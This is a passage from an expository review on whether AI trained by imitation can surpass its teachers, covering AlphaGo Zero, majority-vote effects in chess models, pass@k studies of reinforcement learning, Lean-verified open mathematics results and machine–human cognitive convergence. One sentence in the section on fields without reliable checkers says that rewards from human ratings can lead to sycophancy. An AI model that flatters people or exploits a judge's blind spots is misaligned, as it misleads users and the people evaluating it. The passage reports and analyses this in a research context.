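The more serious weakness is that all these tests examined finished models, so common tasks may differ from rare ones in ways nobody measured. An experimenter could remove this doubt by training two small models on texts that differ only in whether shifts of 12 or shifts of 13 are common. The theory predicts that each model will do better on the shift that was more common in its training text. If both did better on 13, frequency would not be the explanation. Training a third model to fill in missing words in one of these texts would show whether next-word prediction matters in itself. The experimenter should publish the predictions before training begins.

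The comparison would only be possible with models that are good enough at the tasks. In preliminary tests by McCoy and colleagues, two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0 percent on most tasks. For a small model, sorting short lists might be a better test than ciphers.

Another objection is that a model can avoid the problem by writing and running a program. A few lines of code can decode any shift, 12 as easily as 13. McCoy and colleagues report informally that a version of GPT-4 did much better when it ran code. They see this as support for their approach, since a program should succeed where a next-word predictor has difficulty. This is a fair defence of the explanation, but a user whose model can run code may never notice the weakness.

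To find out how much using code reduces a model's preference for probable text, an experimenter should test one model on the same items with an immediate answer, with written reasoning and with code. When the model uses code, the program, its output and the model's final reply should be recorded separately, because the model could write a worse program for an unusual task, or run a correct program and then change an odd word when reporting the result. If the program prints "otters" and the model reports "others", the preference still affects the answer despite the tool.

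Such changes can occur even without a puzzle to solve. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often corrected typing errors in sentences they were told to repeat exactly. A model can use a program to copy text perfectly, but it has to recognise that it should.

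## Whether a learner can surpass what it was trained on, 2017 to 2026

Next-word prediction trains a model to match what people wrote, including their mistakes. If imitation limits ability, a model trained only this way should never outperform the people who wrote its training text. Board games are a clearer test of this than language, because a player's strength is easy to measure.

### Learning Go from people and from self-play

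AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It trained first on games between people, then on games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns to copy it.

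AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. It started with random weights, so its first games were random too. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's own first choice. Gradient descent then reduced

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ*π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>

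plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability the network gave to move *a*, and *π*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability the search gave it. If the network gave a move 10 percent and the search gave it 60 percent, training raises the network's figure. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

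AlphaGo Zero still learned partly by imitation, but it imitated its own search, which remained stronger than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the final network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The game results also supplied information that did not come from any person.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design for three days on amateur games from an online Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a collection of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 percent after three days of self-play. AlphaGo Zero was still the stronger player, having overtaken the human-trained player within the first 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero's network that trained for 40 days predicted 51.3 percent.

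This comparison is more informative than AlphaGo Zero's best-known result, a 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, because that version also had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues tested two design changes separately, each added about 600 Elo points.

A match between AlphaGo Zero and another version, AlphaGo Master, comes closer to testing path dependence. Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and hand-designed board features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11, about what its 327-point Elo lead predicts. The human games may have had a lasting effect on Master, but the hand-designed features could also have held it back, and the two effects cannot be separated using this match.

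During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and it later favoured previously unknown variations. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This was true of Go, a game with exact rules, in which a program can play 4.9 million games in three days and determine the winner of each.

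### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A learner can also surpass its teachers by imitation alone if the teachers make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each have a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two moves, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. A learner that copies the majority's choice is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 teachers, it is right 75.3 percent of the time.

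*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) showed that a network trained on many people's moves can hold a vote of this kind without anyone programming it to. The network gives each move a probability that reflects how often players chose it. To pick a move, the program usually raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If four moves have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most popular move to 53 percent, and 0.1 raises it to 95 percent. At temperatures close to zero, the program always plays that move.

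Zhang and colleagues prove that, at a temperature of 1, a model cannot score higher on average than its best teacher if every teacher contributes equally in every position. The model's average score is then the average of the teachers' scores.

A low temperature removes this limit if a single teacher usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random. It can also remove it if several teachers are good at different things. Suppose one player always finds the best of ten moves in openings and plays at random in endings, while another does the reverse. In openings, the best move makes up 55 percent of their combined moves and each of the others 5 percent, so a model trained on both players always plays the best move at a low temperature. The same is true in endings, whereas each player alone finds the best move in only 55 percent of positions if openings and endings are equally common.

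The experiment resembles the test for a ceiling proposed earlier, in which a network learns chess only by predicting club players' moves. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, on games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The networks received the moves and results as text, with no board and no rules. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

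At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third network did not surpass the players it was trained on. None of the networks was strong by human standards, since Lichess gives every new player a provisional rating of 1,500.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000 is not just random mistakes. As evidence, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players. Players rated 1,500 may all lack the same knowledge, which a vote among them cannot supply.

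Voting doesn't help the three players in the earlier example either if they all learned the same openings from the same faulty book. They will be right or wrong together, so the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. Voting makes matters worse in a position that tempts players into a particular mistake. If each of three players has a 40 percent chance of avoiding it, the majority avoids it only 35.2 percent of the time. A low temperature can make a model always choose a popular mistake, and the same applies to an LLM whose training text repeats a common misconception.

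Most of the improvement in chess came from a minority of positions. According to Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. The vote can only select a move that some of the teachers played.

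### Measuring what reinforcement learning adds

Most leading LLMs are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. If rewards let them discover new methods, as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero, any limit left by pretraining would be temporary. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with a known one, and for coding, it ran tests.

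Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In practice, an experimenter makes *n* attempts, counts the *c* correct ones and calculates

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Averaging this figure over all the problems gives the model's score.

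Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on first attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. In an invented example, a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
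|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent | 50 percent |
| 35 | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| 256 | 99 percent | 50 percent |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and geometry problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores, in percent, were:

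| Stage of training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model given repeated attempts solved 23 of 30 questions from a US mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

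A base model could score well on pass@256 by guessing, especially when the answer is a small whole number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model answered 25 of the hardest correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

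Yue and colleagues' conclusion that base models consistently win with enough attempts is slightly too strong. On MATH500, an easier problem set, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent after 150 training steps and fell below its starting value only later. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning methods, all six did slightly better than the base model on this measure. In a test on only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that base models tend to give high probability to the solutions that trained models write, which suggests that those solutions are not new.

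Training on solutions written by a stronger model instead raised scores at every number of attempts, so the smaller model gained methods it had lacked. This would be expected if the base model's training data had limited what it could do, since the stronger model gave it better solutions to copy.

### Why rewards may not lead to new methods

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes, just as natural selection can only keep variants that arise. In the experiment with the 2,000 problems, the model made eight attempts at each one. GRPO, a common method, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, it scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38. If all eight fail, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model has a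 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, only 0.8 percent of its groups of eight will contain a success.

Yue and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why self-play worked in Go. A Go player has at most 362 options each turn, while an LLM chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. An LLM that started with random weights would almost never reach a right answer. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but it keeps most attempts close to familiar text. If rewards mainly adjust what pretraining supplied, o1-preview's remaining sensitivity to probable answers is not surprising.

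Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, however, found in *ProRL* (2025) that after longer reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, a small model solved some problems that its starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the longer training either brought no such gain or reduced coverage, in line with the results of Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims improvements beyond the base model, using a curriculum, which usually means a planned progression from easier to harder problems.

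A curriculum might help a model learn from hard problems from which it previously learned nothing. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0.1 to 10 percent, the share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success rises from 0.8 to 57 percent. Making more attempts at each problem should have a similar effect. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, though the base model still did better with enough attempts.

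Longer training alone cannot explain the new abilities, because coverage fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. Liu and colleagues used more varied tasks and took steps to stop the model from settling on a few methods too early, including a penalty for departing too far from an earlier version of the model. Yue and colleagues tried a weak penalty of this kind, and it reduced coverage. An experiment would have to vary the length of training, the mix of tasks and the penalty separately to show which matters.

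Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 37,600 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy to 99 percent per step, it will succeed 37 percent of the time. The trained model can now complete a proof that the base model could not complete in a reasonable number of attempts, even though it has learned no new step. The longer the task, the less it matters in practice whether the base model already gave the solution a tiny probability.

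### Sutton's case for learning from experience

In 2025, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that LLMs have the wrong starting point, because text records what a person said in some situation, while a learner that tries things for itself finds out what happens next. In Sutton's view, a model trained on text has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. He therefore denied that the text gives it prior knowledge, which he said must be a first guess about something that experience can check. He also said that the models do not learn from surprises once they are in use.

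Patel replied that pretraining gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from rewards. Pretraining has the same role in the argument about groups of eight attempts. He also pointed out that models trained to solve mathematics problems do have a goal and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning, while facts about the physical world have to be learned by acting in it.

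Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy, and that psychologists recognise no basic animal learning process called imitation. He added that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting. Finding a seal, making bait and preparing the meat safely take so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so young hunters have to copy their elders and make small adjustments. Sutton accepted this account but called culture a small addition to trial and error.

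Henrich's example shows that imitation and improvement can work together. Each generation of hunters copies almost everything and changes a little, and over many generations the group can learn far more than any early member knew. Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution is another reply to Sutton, since even a newborn zebra does not learn everything from experience.

Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that AI methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master fits this pattern. But he told Patel that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad in principle, and speculated that the trouble is that researchers become attached to it. If so, the problem lies with the researchers and would not leave a network that started from text with a lasting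 defect.

Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He said they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back.

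Many developers hope to make up for that shortage with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because a simulated world is always much smaller than the real one. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, he said experts would have to work out what data it needs before anyone could generate them, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

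When the interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator after comparing it with real roads. He would rather the agent build and correct its own simulator. Javed and Sutton both have a commercial interest in this position, and their approach depends on unproven methods for learning continually without losing old knowledge or the capacity to learn. Sutton thinks forgetting can be cured with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues tested as a remedy for loss of plasticity.

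A direct comparison would give the same stream of experience to two agents, one already trained on text and the other untrained. In Go, an initially untrained agent overtook the network trained on human games in a day. Nobody has shown this for a task as broad as those that LLMs perform. In most such tasks, an agent that began by acting randomly would succeed so rarely that it would have little to learn from.

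### Unsolved mathematics problems as a test

An open mathematics problem is a hard test of whether a model is limited by its training text, because that text contains no known solution to copy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its model Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quartz reported that these proofs contained no "sorry", the label for a missing step in Lean.

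Anyone with the files can run this check, so it does not depend on trusting OpenAI. It shows that the conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The account of who did the work comes from OpenAI, which says that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped write the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean.

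Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate. Ten solutions could come from a model that solves most of the problems it attempts or from one that solves 1 percent of a thousand. But one correct solution would be enough to answer the narrower question of whether a model can go beyond its sources.

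*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark that addresses the missing success rate. It consists of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first tests, in which five AI systems worked without help on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or two problems.

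By late October 2026, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI (2026). This total includes solutions by people and by AI systems outside the official tests, so it is not a score for any model. In an official test, a model gets one attempt per problem and 72 hours to work. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any tested model was June 2026, before the first of these solutions appeared, so the models could not simply have memorised them.

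The low score partly reflects how Bloom chose the problems. He picked difficult ones that were still open after AI systems had spent months solving others. Earlier successes could have the opposite bias, since a problem may stay open for decades because few mathematicians have worked on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asked how hard people had previously tried to solve the first Erdős problems that AI systems solved.

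Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results claimed by OpenAI in fields such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography, and mentions advances reported by Anthropic and Google. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge the use of AI rises from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These acknowledgements are evidence that mathematicians use AI, but some of the work may later prove wrong or minor.

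The verified proofs rule out a strict ceiling on the finished systems, since those systems have produced correct results that no person had published. A model might find such a proof by combining known techniques from fields whose experts rarely talk to one another, as the chess model combined one player's openings with another's endings, or by finding a new technique. Lean accepts both kinds of proof, so verification does not show which kind the model produced.

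The proofs also don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. A developer could test this by running a base model and its trained version on the same open problems, with the same total budget and with Lean checking every attempt. If the base model solved as many, the trained version's advantage would be efficiency. The test would need more solvable problems than the current benchmark offers, because with two successes out of 68, a difference could easily be due to chance.

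### Fields without a reliable checker

When a program can check answers, more attempts can make up for a low success rate. A model with a 2 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt will probably succeed within 256 attempts, and Lean will identify the correct proof. More attempts help less if the judge accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept the 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 29 percent of the accepted answers would be correct. Further attempts would produce more accepted answers, but the same share of them would be wrong.

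Training on that judge's decisions would reward the errors the judge misses along with the correct answers. For example, rewards based on human ratings can lead to sycophancy. The success of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming therefore does not automatically carry over to law, history or management, where no program can mark an answer. No comparable verified results appear to exist for those fields.

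Even in mathematics, answers can't always be checked quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by leading experts. The attempts were long arguments in specialised areas, and OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether they are correct without expert review. A proof written in Lean, which a computer can check, removes much of that difficulty, but someone has to produce it first.

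In medicine and engineering, real-world results eventually show whether an answer is right, but they come slowly. AlphaGo Zero received the results of 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. If each result took a day, as a quick laboratory test might, getting that many one after another would take more than 13,000 years. Laboratories can run tests in parallel, and a learner that starts with human knowledge needs fewer tests. This is a practical reason to keep the pretraining that Sutton distrusts.

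## Whether machine cognition is converging on human cognition, 2014 to 2026

A machine that outperforms human experts may use methods they would recognise or quite different ones. If the process that shapes a mind determines what it is like, machines should diverge from people as they improve, because training on text or photographs has little in common with natural selection. If the structure of the world determines it, machines and people should become more alike, because both have to deal with the same objects and regularities. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately, give some support to each prediction, since their lenses are alike but their retinas are not.

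### Early matches with the visual cortex

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared artificial networks with neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes the method that is now standard. Experimenters show the same images to a monkey and a network. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network, then test the formula on further recordings. The network's score is the score of its best-fitting layer.

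Networks trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than networks trained directly to predict neural responses. The networks also processed images in roughly the same order as the brain. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reports that early layers best predicted early visual areas and late layers best predicted IT cortex. For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to match the neurons better.

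This match is expected if the structure of the world determines how learners represent it, but some of the match may come from the networks' architecture. Most were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex.

### Measuring agreement between networks

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

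A network represents each input as a list of numbers, but one cannot compare two networks' lists number by number, because their units differ. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the *k* images that a vision network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the *k* captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

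score = (1/*n*) × Σ |*A*<sub>*i*</sub> ∩ *B*<sub>*i*</sub>| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of captioned images, and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> are the two lists of neighbours for item *i*. If *k* is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a harbour share three items, the photograph scores 0.3.

The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of vision networks. More detailed captions also increased the similarity. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision network was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects weak similarity or strong similarity obscured by noise.

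*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average by chance. With 10 neighbours (*k*) and 1,001 images (*n*), that is 0.01. A score of 0.16 would be far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours would still differ between the two networks.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world, where a network learns which observations tend to occur close together. Its measure of the similarity between observations *a* and *b* then approaches, apart from a constant,

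log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)]

If gulls appear in 1 percent of all scenes but in 20 percent of those near a harbour, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. If gulls and harbours were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. A network trained on photographs and another trained on captions would learn the same values if each event had a distinct photograph and a distinct caption. But real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a photograph can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

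Gröger and colleagues found that size alone can make networks look more alike. On some measures, the similarity expected by chance grows with the length of the lists of numbers being compared. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to produce a high score by luck.

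Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of images and captions many times and repeating the comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only similarity above the level that shuffled pairs produced. Convergence largely disappeared on measures of the overall arrangement of inputs. The networks still matched on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. For example, two networks may both place beaches among the nearest scenes to a harbour, but at different distances.

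*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation. The shuffling test makes it unlikely that the agreement about neighbours is due to chance, but it cannot show that reality itself is the cause, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided which to publish. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

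Agreement between networks does not show that they agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a further prediction from the hypothesis, that if brains share the representation networks are approaching, larger and more capable models should match brains better.

### Texture, shape and a declining match

Vision networks had already shown a clear difference from people in how much they relied on shape. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs, chose it only 22 percent of the time.

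Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on copies of the photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. This network chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came mostly from the original data, in which texture was a good enough clue. By 2023, Google's ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87 percent of the time.

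By this behavioural measure, machines have become more like people, but their match with neurons has worsened. Linsley and colleagues report that the match with IT cortex improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained roughly half the variation in neural responses. Networks more accurate than that matched the neurons less well.

A second set of monkey recordings gave a similar result for hundreds of networks, 111 of which recognised objects about as well as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

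To find out why, Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which people marked the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object. They compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. The best-matching network accounted for about half the variation in the human marks, and more accurate networks matched them much less well. The newer networks made more use of backgrounds, and sometimes of watermarks, which can help to classify Internet photographs but would not have helped monkeys to find food.

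This divergence can be reduced. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people, the networks' decisions became more human-like and their match with IT neurons improved. But this similarity came from human data that the experimenters had added to the training objective.

The decline contradicts the prediction that better models will match brains better, at least for vision and this measure of similarity. It does not contradict the finding that networks resemble one another. Networks share photographs, training methods and benchmarks that monkeys do not, so they could become more like each other while becoming less like brains.

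### Signs of a workspace in a language model

Language models provide stronger evidence that a machine can develop a human-like organisation by itself. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where they can all use it. People can report this information and reason with it.

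Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a thousand text samples to calculate how a small change in the model's internal activity affects the words it produces then or later. This gave them a pattern of activity for each token in the vocabulary. When a pattern is active, the model is disposed to produce that token, though it may not do so. They call this set of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes used in the calculation.

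In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space, although neither number appeared in the sentence. In another, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed the model's deliberate answers. It said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. Routine prediction was unaffected, and the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

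The experimenters chose the patterns only for their connection with words the model might say, so the model's use of them in reasoning was a discovery. Neither its architecture nor its training objective requires such a division. A shared format may be useful to any system that works in steps, because one part can record a result for many others to use.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, consider the finding a landmark. They helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they also list important differences:

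| Feature | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of information | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Sudden for some ambiguous inputs, but not yet fully tested |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items in working memory | About 25 concepts, perhaps forming around six ideas |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Overlapping patterns in ordinary units |
| Sustained activity | Loops between brain regions | One pass through the layers per token, with a loop only through the text produced |

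Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past episodes. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space shares only some of the architecture of the human workspace. The two are therefore alike more in function than in construction. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Another way to compare minds is to see whether a model makes the same choices as people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a model trained for this purpose. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments.

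In 159 of the 160 experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants absent from its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It predicted people better than artificial players, with 64 percent accuracy for people and 35 percent for artificial players in a set of economic games. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model's internal activity also became more closely aligned with human brain activity, although its training included no brain recordings.

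Several cognitive scientists told Science (2025) that Centaur does not accurately mimic human cognitive processes. One of them, Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol, compares Centaur and the mind to digital and analogue clocks, which can show the same time but work differently. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, his group found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and that it could be prompted to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond.

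The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the data are valuable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers must examine a model's training data carefully before interpreting its performance. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion weights on the same kind of data. Size did not limit how well they predicted choices in Psych-101, though larger models did better on experiments outside it. The paper concludes that such models are not theories of cognition, because they do not specify how a person produces a choice.

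Centaur is weak evidence for convergence in any case, because it was trained to match human choices. It shows that a language model can learn to imitate those choices, but not whether machines become human-like without being trained to.

### Shared errors and the influence of human text

Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence of convergence than shared right answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Many people wrongly accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. People are better at rejecting "All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore, mice are insects", which has the same form but a false conclusion. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical reasoning a content effect.

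Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, show content effects, meaning that they reasoned more accurately when what they had learned about the world supported the logical answer. One of the tests was the Wason selection task, in which a person decides which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "A card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other" and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the right choice is A and 7. Most people get this wrong. They do much better if the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and the cards describe customers in a bar. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

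The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that people do well on some versions of this task because natural selection gave them a special ability to detect cheats. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, so their results could mean that ordinary learning is enough to produce a content effect. But the models learned from text written by people who reason this way, so they could have copied the effect instead.

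This confound applies to almost every similarity between people and language models. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) warns against treating agreement with human answers as evidence of shared mechanisms. The confound affects the workspace finding less, because text does not show how the writer's brain is organised. Even so, learning to predict people who report and reason about only some of their thoughts might favour a similar division in the model.

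The most reliable way to tell convergence from copying is to study a machine that learned without any record of human behaviour. AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play. It had no human games to copy, so the similarity must have come from the game itself. The convergence was only partial, because AlphaGo Zero later preferred variations that were new to professionals.

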